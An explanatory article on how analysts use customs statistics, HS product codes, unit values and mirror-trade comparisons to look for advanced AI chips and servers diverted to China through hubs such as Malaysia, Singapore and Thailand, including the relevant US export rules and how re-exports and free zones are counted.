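# Customs statistics and mirror-trade comparison in the search for diverted AI chips

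## What customs statistics record and why they are used to look for diverted AI chips

Customs statistics are the monthly totals that governments compile from the declarations traders file when goods cross a border. Since 2022, analysts, journalists and officials have used them to look for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips that reach China in breach of United States export rules. Most of these chips come from Nvidia and run inside AI servers, which are computers built around several of them. The United States requires a licence to send the most advanced ones to China. Diversion means moving a controlled chip or server to a buyer or country without the required licence. The main suspected routes run through third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

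Nobody publishes a register of who owns these chips. Even the Malaysian government lacks one, and in November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers so that the authorities could track where the chips end up. Trade figures fill some of the gap because they are free, official and published monthly, and because AI servers are expensive enough to change the totals noticeably. These figures have also entered the policy debate. When US officials drafted curbs on Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* cited trade data showing a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia as part of the background.

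### One server, several declarations

One example of this route is a server rack holding 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, which was found in a Shanghai data centre, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte Technology, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, traced its serial numbers to a Malaysian buyer, to which it had shipped the rack as a sample unit in late 2025. Gigabyte says it held every required permit and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer, which it has not named, for an explanation.

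Such a rack starts at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips that Nvidia designs. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Much of that memory comes from South Korea, so importers declare it separately, as memory, when it enters Taiwan. The parts usually stay in Taiwan while a server maker mounts the chips on boards and the boards in a rack. Three Taiwanese firms, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of the world's AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* (2026). A chip trucked from TSMC's plant to a server factory in Taiwan crosses no border, so trade statistics don't record the trip.

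When the finished machine ships from Taiwan to Malaysia, the exporter files an export declaration in Taiwan, and the buyer or its agent files an import declaration in Malaysia. These two filings cover the first leg, from the maker's country to a hub, which is any place that AI hardware passes through on its way elsewhere, whether or not some of it stays. If the rack goes on to China, the second leg should produce an export declaration in Malaysia and an import declaration in Hong Kong or on the mainland. One diverted server can therefore leave up to four official records in three places.

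Customs statistics depend on traders declaring their goods honestly, and smugglers have reason to misdeclare them. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of the country's main airport and found 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the traders had declared the servers as electric components and meant to send them on to another Asian country without a permit. If the officers had let the shipment through, any record of it would have listed the wrong product. Import and export totals may also exclude goods in free zones or in transit.

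American law governs where the rack may go, but US trade figures do not include a rack shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, because it never passes through an American port. The figures are useful for machines that start in the United States, and there may be more of these, since Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are all adding factories there and in Mexico.

### What becomes public

A customs declaration describes one shipment in some detail. Statistical offices add up thousands of them and publish only a few of the fields.

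| Published field | What it holds | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | The HS code that the trader chose, from a product list identical worldwide to six digits | Cheap and very expensive computers can share a code |
| Value | The declared price, usually without international freight and insurance for exports (FOB) and with them for imports (CIF) | The same server has one value on leaving and another on arrival |
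| Quantity or weight | Pieces, kilograms or both | Value divided by quantity gives only a rough idea of the product |
| Partner country | For exports, the last destination the exporter knows of; for imports, usually the country of origin | A rack sold to a Malaysian buyer counts as an export to Malaysia, whatever the buyer does next |
| Month | When customs processed the filing | Goods that leave at the end of March can arrive in April's figures |

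Customs statistics omit the buyer's name. They also omit the chip model and the buyer's intended use, which determine whether a licence was necessary. Gigabyte could trace its rack to a customer because it had serial numbers. An outside analyst would have seen the same shipment, at best, as a few million dollars within a national total for one broad class of computer.

The US government has just begun collecting the missing details for part of this trade. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters may send advanced chips to American-owned customers in five named countries without a licence if they file monthly reports. The reports cover the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination and any further end users, the product name, the chips' processing performance, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). They go to the Bureau of Industry and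 Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and outside analysts are unlikely to see them. When commenters asked in 2023 what licensing data it might release, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a statute requires it to withhold certain categories of information unless release serves the national interest.

### The public series and how soon they appear

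Taiwan's figures are the usual starting point because so many AI servers are first shipped from there. The customs service collects the declarations, and Taiwan's International Trade Administration runs a public database of exports, searchable by product code, destination and month. The data come out quickly. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* drew on March 2025 figures that were already circulating on 15 April, and TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) had the April data by 12 May.

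The TrendForce headline refers to Malaysia's imports, but the figure came from the Taiwanese government and records what Taiwan sent to Malaysia. The source data do not include the chip model; "NVIDIA" is an inference from the product code and the size of the sums. For March 2025, Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion and TrendForce puts them at $2.40 billion, both citing the International Trade Administration. A revision or a wider choice of codes could account for the difference. Anyone who quotes such a figure should record the codes and the date on which they looked it up.

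These totals are also too large for a single case to show up in them. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a recent Nvidia accelerator at around $50,000, so the 72 chips in Gigabyte's rack would be worth about $3.6 million, or about 0.2% of the lower of the two March totals. Ordinary month-to-month variation would hide a diversion of that size, and only hundreds of diverted racks could visibly change the trend.

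The hubs' own statistical offices publish a little later than Taiwan's. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2026) for December 2025 came out on 20 January 2026. The office labels its newest month as preliminary, and its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025) states that the May 2025 data may change in later issues. Singapore, Hong Kong and Thailand also generally publish within the following month. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is slower to publish product detail, so analysts of the Gulf often have to work from annual figures or from what the suppliers report.

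The US Census Bureau normally publishes American import and export figures about five weeks after the month ends. The December 2025 figures took seven weeks, appearing on 19 February 2026, after a government shutdown in the autumn had disrupted the publication schedule. UN Comtrade, a United Nations database, gathers national reports into one format. It is the most convenient place to compare two countries' figures, but it contains only what each country has submitted, which may be months old or, for some countries, more than a year old.

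Because the importer's figures come out a week or more after the exporter's, the first news reports of a surge nearly always rely on the exporter's figures alone.

### The rules and the dates to mark on a chart

Advanced AI chips are worth more in Shanghai, where they can be sold only under licence, than in Kuala Lumpur, where they sell freely. The United States created this difference with export controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, took effect on 21 October. They reach hardware made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A covered chip remains covered inside a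 server, so a rack may go to Malaysia without a licence and still need one to leave for China.

In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits on chip performance and, from 17 November, extended the licence requirement to more than 40 additional countries. The list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE and Vietnam, but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. For the next three years exporters could ship servers to the last three countries without a US licence, provided that the buyer had no parent company in China or another embargoed country. This is much of the reason analysts watch Southeast Asia so closely.

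Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the limits for China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that would have put licence requirements or quotas on most of the world, was due to take effect on 15 May, but BIS announced shortly beforehand that it would not enforce it. The date still matters when reading the trade figures because lawful buyers had good reason to stock up before it, which Tom's Hardware gave as one explanation for the spring surge in shipments to Malaysia.

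On 14 July 2025, Malaysia then began to require permits and 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance American AI chips, the Taipei Times reported. The directive also covers transit and transshipment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. It rests on a general clause about goods that might be used for weapons of mass destruction, which fits AI servers poorly. The Rakyat Post wrote in December 2026 that the government admits it has no specific law against re-exporting chips.

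According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page, the United States loosened one export control on 13 January 2026, when it began considering licences case by case for sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Advanced Nvidia hardware could then enter China legally, and product codes do not distinguish an H200 from a chip that is still barred.

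The newest line on the chart marks 19 November 2026, the date of an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned customers. The relevant date for the UAE is 10 July 2026, though lawyers have described its licence requirement differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the new requirements, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) treats it as carried over from July, and the official text supports that reading. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that on 10 July BIS upgraded the country's status and let its government and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence, but kept the requirement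 for everyone else.

The November rule will probably affect the figures soon. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though goods already on their way had 30 days to arrive. December will be the first full month under the rule, and Taiwan should publish its figures for that month in January 2027. A steep fall would show that the rule had stopped shipments, but it would be weak evidence of how many earlier shipments had been heading for China, because the pause also affects honest buyers.

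The same rule restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies, which customs statistics never recorded. Until November, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any hardware to China, so Chinese demand could raise Malaysia's imports for years without any servers leaving the data centre. The rule now requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly the output of 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

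### The questions that the figures can help answer

Analysts use the statistics to answer a few questions. One is whether a trade flow, such as shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia, rose sharply after one of these dates, and by more than new data centres there would explain. Another is whether two countries' records agree. A mirror comparison checks Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia against Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan, which describe the same goods. The hardest question is whether the hardware is still where the seller sent it. To answer it, an analyst has to subtract a hub's onward shipments from its imports and judge whether its data centres could hold the remainder.

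## The product codes that cover GPUs and AI servers

Answering each of these questions starts with choosing product codes, because statistical offices publish trade data at no finer level. No six-digit code is specific to AI chips or AI servers. Customs authorities use the codes mainly to work out the duty on a product, and the categories for computers predate AI servers. An analyst therefore has to pick the few codes that include AI hardware and estimate how much of the trade recorded under them is something else.

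### How a code is built

The product list is the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization normally reviews every five years. Longer codes cover narrower categories of goods. The first two digits give the chapter. Chapter 84 covers machinery, including computers, and chapter 85 covers electrical equipment, including integrated circuits. The first four digits give the heading, such as 8471 for "automatic data processing machines", the legal term for computers. The first six give the subheading, such as 8471.50.

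The first six digits of a code, and the wording attached to them, are the same in every country that uses the Harmonized System. Vanuatu's online tariff, in Vanuatu Electronic Single Window's *Section 16*, describes subheading 8471.80 as "Other units of automatic data processing machines", and the subheading should cover the same goods in Taiwan.

Each country adds its own digits after the sixth. Dell (2019) lists one Inspiron laptop under 8471.30.0100 in the United States and under numbers such as 8471309000 and 84713010 in other jurisdictions. Only the first six digits match, so a comparison of two countries' records can't use more than six digits, even when one country publishes more detail.

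*Automatic data processing machines and units thereof*, an unofficial guide from Goods Across Borders, lists the eight subheadings of heading 8471. Laptops fall under 8471.30, which covers portable computers of up to 10 kilograms with a processor, a keyboard and a display. Storage units fall under 8471.70. AI servers fall under neither, so six-digit figures separate them from laptops and storage units, while four-digit figures combine all three.

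The most popular source is the public database of Taiwan's International Trade Administration. Tom's Hardware reports that it could search this database only by four-digit heading, so it could not distinguish expensive AI servers from cheap notebooks in the exports to Malaysia. But the same article includes a post about the narrower code 84718 by Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing power, so more detailed Taiwanese figures are evidently available.

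### Where a chip, a board, a server and a rack land

People in the industry use "GPU" both for the chip and for the board that carries it, but the two have different codes.

A packaged chip that is not yet on a board falls under 8542.31, the subheading for processors and controllers. The wording includes processors "combined with memories", so the code also covers a GPU packaged with fast memory. For exports, the United States has a ten-digit number just for graphics processing units, shown in Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, a page on a site that republishes government trade data. That number still covers both gaming chips and AI chips, and its export figures, like other American figures, exclude whatever Taiwan ships directly to other countries.

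Once a manufacturer mounts the chip on an accelerator board, which plugs into a server, the usual code is 8473.30, for parts and accessories of computers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia uses this code for its accelerators and graphics cards. Nvidia publishes such classifications as a convenience, and its *Export Regulations* page disclaims any warranty that they are correct. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) answers importers' questions about codes in published letters. One of these, *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), also uses 8473.30 for an external graphics unit, a box that adds a graphics card to a computer.

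Heim, however, saw the pattern he associated with AI chips in 8471.80. That code is defensible because the legal notes to chapter 84 describe a "unit" of a computer, roughly, as a device that is mainly for use with computers, connects to the central processor and exchanges data with it in a usable form. An accelerator board meets all three conditions. Taiwanese exporters may therefore record a board as a "unit" when an American importer would record it as a "part".

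A complete server with eight GPUs goes in 8471.50, which covers processing units that don't come with a keyboard and screen in the same housing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia puts its DGX and HGX servers there. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classified a Dell rack server that can hold up to six GPUs under 8471.50.0150 in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). CBP's *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) assigned the same ten-digit number to gaming PCs from Canada. Even the most detailed American import figures therefore combine data-centre servers with gaming PCs.

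A full rack is harder to classify. Gigabyte's rack in Shanghai, for example, would have arrived as one cabinet containing compute trays, network switches, power supplies and cooling. Subheading 8471.50 fits best because the rack's main function is processing. Subheading 8471.49 covers computers that arrive as complete systems, but the chapter notes require such a system to include an input unit and an output unit, such as a keyboard and a display, and a rack normally has neither.

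If the maker ships the rack in pieces, its value is split among several tariff codes. The compute trays would probably go in 8471.50 and the network switches in heading 8517, which covers telephones and other communications equipment. The cabinet can count as furniture. *The tariff classification and country of origin of computer server cabinets* (2026), a ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), put empty steel cabinets of about 448 pounds each in 9403.10. The word "rack" on an invoice is also a poor guide to the code. CBP (2024) classified a tape library that the importer called a "Server Rack" under 8471.70, the code for storage units.

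| Code | What it covers | AI hardware in it | Ordinary goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processor and controller chips | Packaged GPUs not yet on a board | Processors for phones and laptops, microcontrollers |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards | Motherboards, consumer graphics cards |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator boards, in some countries' records | Other add-in cards |
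| 8471.50 | Processing units | Eight-GPU servers, compute trays, probably full racks | Gaming desktops, web and database servers |

A small difference in a product can change its code, as with motherboards. CBP's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019) put a board imported for the server maker ZT Systems in 8471.50, but CBP's *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021) put another in 8473.30. This is probably because American practice treats a motherboard with a central processor (CPU) already on it as a processing unit, and one without as a part.

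The same distinction applies to AI hardware. Nvidia sells server makers an eight-GPU assembly, called HGX, that has no CPU. By the motherboard logic it would be a part, although Nvidia reportedly classifies it under 8471.50. Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell boards carry a CPU beside the GPUs, so they fit 8471.50 better. As buyers move from plug-in accelerators to these boards, trade could shift from 8473.30 to 8471.50 even if the amount of computing power crossing the border stayed the same.

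### An Nvidia board in court

Importers, the customs service and the courts do not always agree on a product's code, and one dispute over an Nvidia board took more than three years to reach a judgment. Atlas Power, then the largest GPU-based cryptocurrency miner in North America, imported Nvidia's CMP 170HX boards from China in October and November 2021. The board carries a version of the GA100, the chip design behind Nvidia's A100, whose export to China the US restricted a year later. Nvidia had disabled the board's graphics functions and sold it for mining.

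Customs accepted 8473.30.1180, the code Atlas had declared, and charged the 25% duty that applied to Chinese goods under it. Atlas did not dispute the code, but claimed an exemption for certain boards within it. When the case reached the US Court of International Trade, the government argued instead for 8543.90.68, a leftover category for parts of electrical machines that the tariff doesn't list elsewhere.

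In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), Judge Lisa Wang found that the board was a part or an accessory because it could do nothing until someone plugged it into a machine with a CPU. She then considered whether Atlas's mining servers were legally computers, which requires that users can program them freely. The government said they were not, since they ran a custom version of Linux that only mined cryptocurrency, but its own expert agreed that Atlas could remove that system and install another. Finally, the board had to be mainly for use with computers, and Wang found that it had no use apart from them. The leftover category therefore didn't apply, because a more specific one did.

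Atlas still owed the duty. The exemptions covered boards that render images on a screen, boards that improve a computer's graphics performance, and unfinished logic boards. A board with no display output met neither graphics description. Atlas also argued that the boards were unfinished because it had later installed faster firmware, but Wang found that they already worked on arrival.

AI accelerators resemble the mining board in the ways that mattered to the court. They depend on a host computer, and the data-centre models have no socket for a screen. The court's reasoning should therefore apply to them, at least to boards without a CPU. But it binds only American customs, and it is hard to reconcile with the use of 8471.80, since Wang treated such a board as a part rather than a machine in its own right. If the government had won, these boards would have moved to chapter 85, outside the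 codes that most analysts add up.

Honest traders and officials can give the same board three different codes, and an exporter can declare a shipment under one code while the importer declares it under another. Adding 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 together before comparing two countries removes most of these false differences, but it also brings more ordinary goods into the totals.

### Why the January 2026 tariff needed performance limits

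*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a US proclamation in the Federal Register, imposed a 25% tariff from 15 January on a few advanced AI chips and products containing them. It named the same three codes: 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. Because these codes also cover gaming PCs, motherboards and ordinary servers, the proclamation added two technical tests to narrow the tariff.

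The tests concern total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In the proclamation's example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory.

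A product pays the tariff if it contains a chip inside either of two narrow windows:

| | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower window | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Upper window | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Nvidia's H200, in its usual server version, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a score of about 15,800, and its bandwidth is about 4,800, so it falls in the lower window. The older H100 has the same processing score but a bandwidth of only about 3,350, so it falls outside both windows. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 with a bandwidth of 6,000, which puts it in the upper window. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high for either window, so no duty is owed on them.

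Only two products fit, and the reason seems to be the new licences for China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), a law firm's summary, links the tariff to those licences, which require chips made abroad to come to the United States for testing before they go on to China. The United States collects the 25% tariff when the chips enter. Imports for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses are exempt. An H200 sent to China by this route appears in both American import and American export figures, even though no one in the United States uses it.

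Importers of anything under the three codes must now declare whether the tariff applies. The proclamation created a separate tariff number, 9903.79.02, for goods that share the codes but fall outside the technical limits, so a business importing gaming PCs has to file it too. This lets customs separate H200s from desktops. The monthly tables are still organised by the underlying product codes, so outsiders can't get a data series for AI chips from the declarations alone.

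The word "semiconductor" is no more reliable a guide to the codes than "GPU". Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), another legal summary, notes that the January tariff does not overlap with the existing American tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, which cover only codes in chapters 28, 38 and 85. Someone looking for semiconductor trade who downloads only chapter 85 would miss the accelerator boards and the servers. Specialists also confuse the codes, as when White & Case describes 8471.50 as parts and accessories, which is the description of 8473.30.

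### Whether better codes are coming

A new edition of the Harmonized System takes effect on 1 January 2028. It contains 299 sets of amendments and 428 new subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. The organisation's summary focuses on vaccines, dietary supplements, medical equipment and plastic waste, and mentions no change to heading 8471. The summary covers only the main changes, so smaller ones are possible, but it would probably have mentioned a new international code for AI servers.

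Electric toothbrushes did get their own subheading. The World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*, which link the old edition to the new, explain that trade in the toothbrushes had grown enough to justify it. The tables also help analysts compare data from before and after January 2028. They put "ex" before an old code when only some of its goods move to the new one, which means the two series aren't directly comparable. For a few products the tables list several old codes, because national customs services had been classifying the same goods differently and the organisation's committee had not decided which code was correct.

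A country can act sooner by adding national digits. In the United States, the 484(f) Committee, a group of officials named after a section of the Tariff Act of 1930, decides on new ten-digit numbers, and anyone may request one. The US International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026) lists the changes that took effect on 1 July 2026. They include new numbers for hydrogen-powered fork-lift trucks, pick-up truck bed covers and organic cocoa powder, but nothing changed under 8471, 8473 or 8542.

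It seems that nobody had asked the committee for a code for AI servers. USITC's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2025), which lists the autumn requests, does not name servers, GPUs or accelerator boards, and neither does the edition for spring 2026.

A request might be hard to grant. The committee turned down part of a proposal on battery cells with silicon anodes as "Not Administrable", presumably because an officer cannot see what is inside a cell. A code for chips above a performance limit could meet the same objection, although the January tariff suggests that importers' declarations can overcome it. Officials also sometimes have to merge categories so that the figures don't reveal a company's business, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee* page. Few companies ship AI servers in bulk, so a precise code could expose their sales.

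Malaysia and Thailand build their national codes on an eight-digit list shared by the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, while Taiwan's codes have eleven digits. Extra digits help only if they separate AI hardware from other products. The ten-digit American code for servers, for example, also includes gaming PCs.

### Reading the product from its unit value

When a product code doesn't identify what is in a shipment, an analyst can sometimes infer the contents from the unit value, which is the recorded value divided by the recorded weight or number of pieces. Suppose a $600 laptop weighs 2 kilograms and a $390,000 eight-GPU server weighs 130 kilograms. The laptop is then worth $300 per kilogram and the server $3,000, ten times as much. These are round figures for illustration, but the server price is close to the average of about $407,000 for the 30 servers that Malaysia seized in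 October 2026.

Now take a month in which one country sends another 100,000 kilograms of goods under heading 8471, worth $100.2 million. The average is $1,002 per kilogram, too high for laptops and too low for AI servers. If the flow contains only these two products, the share of AI servers in the weight is

share = (average − laptop value) ÷ (server value − laptop value) = (1,002 − 300) ÷ (3,000 − 300) = 0.26.

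The 200 AI servers weigh 26,000 kilograms and are worth $78 million. The other 74,000 kilograms are 37,000 laptops worth $22.2 million. AI servers make up about a quarter of the weight but more than three quarters of the value.

An analyst gets the same answer from the value per piece only by doing the same calculation. The 37,200 pieces average about $2,700 each, which on its own looks like a month of expensive laptops. The 200 AI servers are easy to miss at a glance because the laptops outnumber them 185 to 1 and pull the average down.

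Changing the assumed prices changes the answer, and some parts of it move more than others:

| Assumption | AI servers | Value of AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 200 | $78.0 million |
| Laptops cost $1,000 each | 154 | $60.2 million |
| AI servers cost $520,000 each | 146 | $75.9 million |

If the price of servers has risen by a third, the estimate of their total value barely changes, but the estimated number of machines falls by a quarter. Prices change between generations of chips, so unit values are better for estimating spending on AI hardware than for estimating how many machines crossed a border. Converting the result into H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, adds another assumption about which chips were inside.

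The calculation also depends on there being only two products. If the month's trade were 50,000 premium laptops at $2,004 each and no AI servers, the total value and weight would be exactly the same. Where a country publishes the number of pieces as well as kilograms, the average weight can help distinguish the two cases, because the premium laptops average 2 kilograms and the mixture with servers about 2.7. But a switch from light laptops to heavier ones could also produce a gap this small.

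Narrower codes make AI hardware easier to identify by its value per kilogram. Six-digit codes separate out laptops, though AI servers still share 8471.50 with gaming PCs and ordinary servers, which are usually far cheaper per kilogram. The difference is even larger in 8473.30, where a 2-kilogram accelerator board priced at $30,000 is worth $15,000 per kilogram, compared with $400 for an $800 consumer graphics card of the same weight. But memory modules are also often shipped under this code. They weigh a few tens of grams and can cost hundreds of dollars, so a surge in memory prices could look like a surge in accelerator shipments.

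Comparing destinations helps to rule out such price swings. If the value per kilogram of Taiwan's exports under 8471.50 jumps for Malaysia but stays flat for countries that buy few AI servers, a general price rise is unlikely to be the cause. The signal is clearest where ordinary trade under the code is small, because a few dozen AI servers can then shift the average.

Sometimes there is no usable quantity to divide the value by. The required reporting unit varies by product, even between neighbouring lines. The American list for July 2026 counts fork-lift trucks by number, most pump parts by the kilogram and some transformer parts both ways. One of the autumn 2025 requests to the 484(f) Committee was to change the units for certain parts in chapters 84, 85 and others. Where a country reports no weight, UN Comtrade may estimate one from a standard price for the product. Dividing the value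 by that estimate only gives back the standard price, so an analyst should leave out any quantity the database flags as estimated.

A shipment of AI servers may also include cables, spare parts or an empty cabinet, and a 200-kilogram cabinet under the same code lowers the value per kilogram even though the chips' price is unchanged. Declared values can be misleading even when the goods are genuine, since a maker sending a sample unit, as Gigabyte did with its rack, may declare a price different from what a customer would pay. Falsely described servers, like those in the Malaysian seizure, are left out of the 8471.50 average.

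## How re-exports, transit and free zones are counted

Statistical offices follow rules about which movements of goods count as trade and which country to name as the partner. Under these rules, a server with the correct product code and price can be missing from a hub's trade figures, or appear in the export figures of two countries, without any smuggling. An analyst who doesn't know the rules can mistake these effects for diversion.

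The rules come from a United Nations manual, *International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (IMTS). Most figures published so far follow the 2010 edition. Its successor, IMTS 2026, was adopted in March 2026, according to the United Nations Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026). IMTS 2026 is now the current edition, but national offices will probably take years to switch to it. The manual is not legally binding, and UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics* describes the national data as "largely complying" with the UN recommendations.

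### What counts as trade

Under the manual, a movement of goods counts as trade if it adds to or subtracts from a country's stock of material resources. Suppose Malaysian firms import 100 servers, keep 70 and send the other 30 on to Thailand. The 30 are re-exports, because they entered the Malaysian stock and left it again without substantial processing. Malaysia should report 100 servers imported and 30 exported, which gives the correct net figure of 70. If Malaysia left re-exports out of its export figures, all 100 would seem to have stayed there.

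Now suppose another 20 servers change ships at a Malaysian port on their way from Taiwan to Thailand. They never join the Malaysian stock, so statisticians leave them out of both imports and exports. The 20 may travel on the same ships as the 30 re-exported servers and spend as long in port. Usually only the paperwork differs. The 20 travel on a through bill of lading, a transport contract that names Thailand as the destination from the start. The 30 have a Malaysian importer who clears them through customs and later files an export declaration.

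The totals also exclude goods that enter for a short time, for a trade fair or a test, if the importer declares them as temporary. The rack that Gigabyte sent to Malaysia as a sample could have been counted or left out, depending on the form its customer filed.

UN Comtrade defines domestic exports as goods that the reporting country produced or substantially transformed. If a Malaysian factory mounts imported accelerator boards in a chassis and exports the finished server, customs may treat the server as a Malaysian product and leave it out of the re-export figures, even if every chip inside it came from Taiwan.

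The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Towards the new IMTS* (2025), a presentation by the manual's chief editors while they were still drafting it, listed "legal goods moved illegally" among the additions to the manual's scope. A diverted AI server would seem to qualify, because the server itself is a legal product. But a statistical office would have to estimate what the traders had hidden, and such estimates are unlikely to appear in a monthly table for one computer code.

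### General and special trade

Countries define their statistical borders differently. Under the general trade system, the border surrounds the whole economic territory, including free zones and customs warehouses, where importers can store goods without paying import duty. Countries using this system count a server as an import when it arrives in a free zone, and as an export if it later leaves for another country.

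Under the special trade system, the statistical border surrounds a smaller area. The strict version covers only goods in free circulation, which customs has released for anyone in the country to buy and use. A server that waits in a free zone and then leaves the country is never counted. The relaxed version adds goods that enter for processing and goods in industrial free zones, where factories operate, but still omits goods in customs warehouses and commercial free zones, where traders store and resell them. AI servers on their way elsewhere are more likely to pass through commercial free zones than industrial ones.

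The 2025 draft of the manual recommended the general system, with relaxed special trade as the fallback and strict special trade only as a last resort. The advice helps anyone looking for diversion, because an airport free zone is a convenient place to redirect a shipment. Malaysian officers found the 30 misdeclared servers in such a zone in October 2026.

### Which country gets the entry

Each shipment needs a partner country, and the manual gives importers and exporters different instructions.

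Importers report the country of origin, where the goods were made or last substantially transformed, and exporters report the last destination they know of. A third category, the country of consignment, is roughly the last country where the goods changed hands or legal status before reaching the importer.

When a reseller in Singapore imports a server made in Taiwan and sells it to a company in Malaysia, Malaysia records an import from Taiwan, the country of origin. The country of consignment is Singapore. Taiwan records an export to Singapore, unless the manufacturer already knew about the Malaysian company, in which case it should name Malaysia as the destination. Singapore records a re-export to Malaysia, but Malaysia's main import table has no matching entry.

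The declared destination is therefore only as accurate as the exporter's knowledge. A buyer who plans to divert a server has every reason not to tell the manufacturer, which then declares the hub as the destination in good faith.

Origin is harder to falsify without physical relabelling, but it conceals the route. If mainland China recorded a diverted Taiwanese server at all, its main import table would list the server under Taiwan, whichever hub it came through. The country of consignment would reveal the hub. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' slides, the new manual was to recommend consignment as a second partner for imports and to encourage countries to record the origin of re-exports. With both origin and consignment recorded, an analyst could look up servers of Taiwanese origin that arrived from Malaysia. The search would still miss hardware that a trader had hidden under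 another code.

### Practice in the six places

Taiwan, the United States, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates all list imports by origin and exports by destination in the tables analysts normally use. They also publish some figure for re-exports. They differ more in how they treat free zones.

| Place | Re-exports | Goods in free zones |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Shown separately, and included in total exports | Included since a switch to general trade in 2016 |
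| United States | Shown separately as "foreign exports" | In "general imports" on arrival; in "imports for consumption" only after leaving the zone |
| Singapore | Shown beside domestic exports | Generally included, except cargo on through bills of lading |
| Malaysia | Shown beside domestic exports in the monthly release | Generally included, except goods in transit |
| Thailand | Shown separately in customs data | Depends on the customs procedure, so check the notes to each series |
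| UAE | Shown separately from non-oil exports | Dubai lists direct, free-zone and warehouse trade separately, so a total may cover one or all of them |

An analyst looking for diverted chips needs re-exports of one product to one destination. Some statistical offices that publish a national split between domestic exports and re-exports don't release that detail, or charge for it. UN Comtrade always has total exports and imports, but it warns that the breakdowns may be missing. It splits exports into domestic exports, re-exports and two categories for goods that cross borders for processing, and a country may report any of these or none. An empty re-export field for 8471.50 can mean that the country re-exported no servers or that it didn't report them.

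The American figures have the most useful split, between "domestic exports" and "foreign exports". Domestic exports are goods made or significantly changed in American factories, while foreign exports are goods that came from abroad and leave in essentially the same condition. The H200s that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China should count as foreign exports, so that series could help analysts follow the legal trade.

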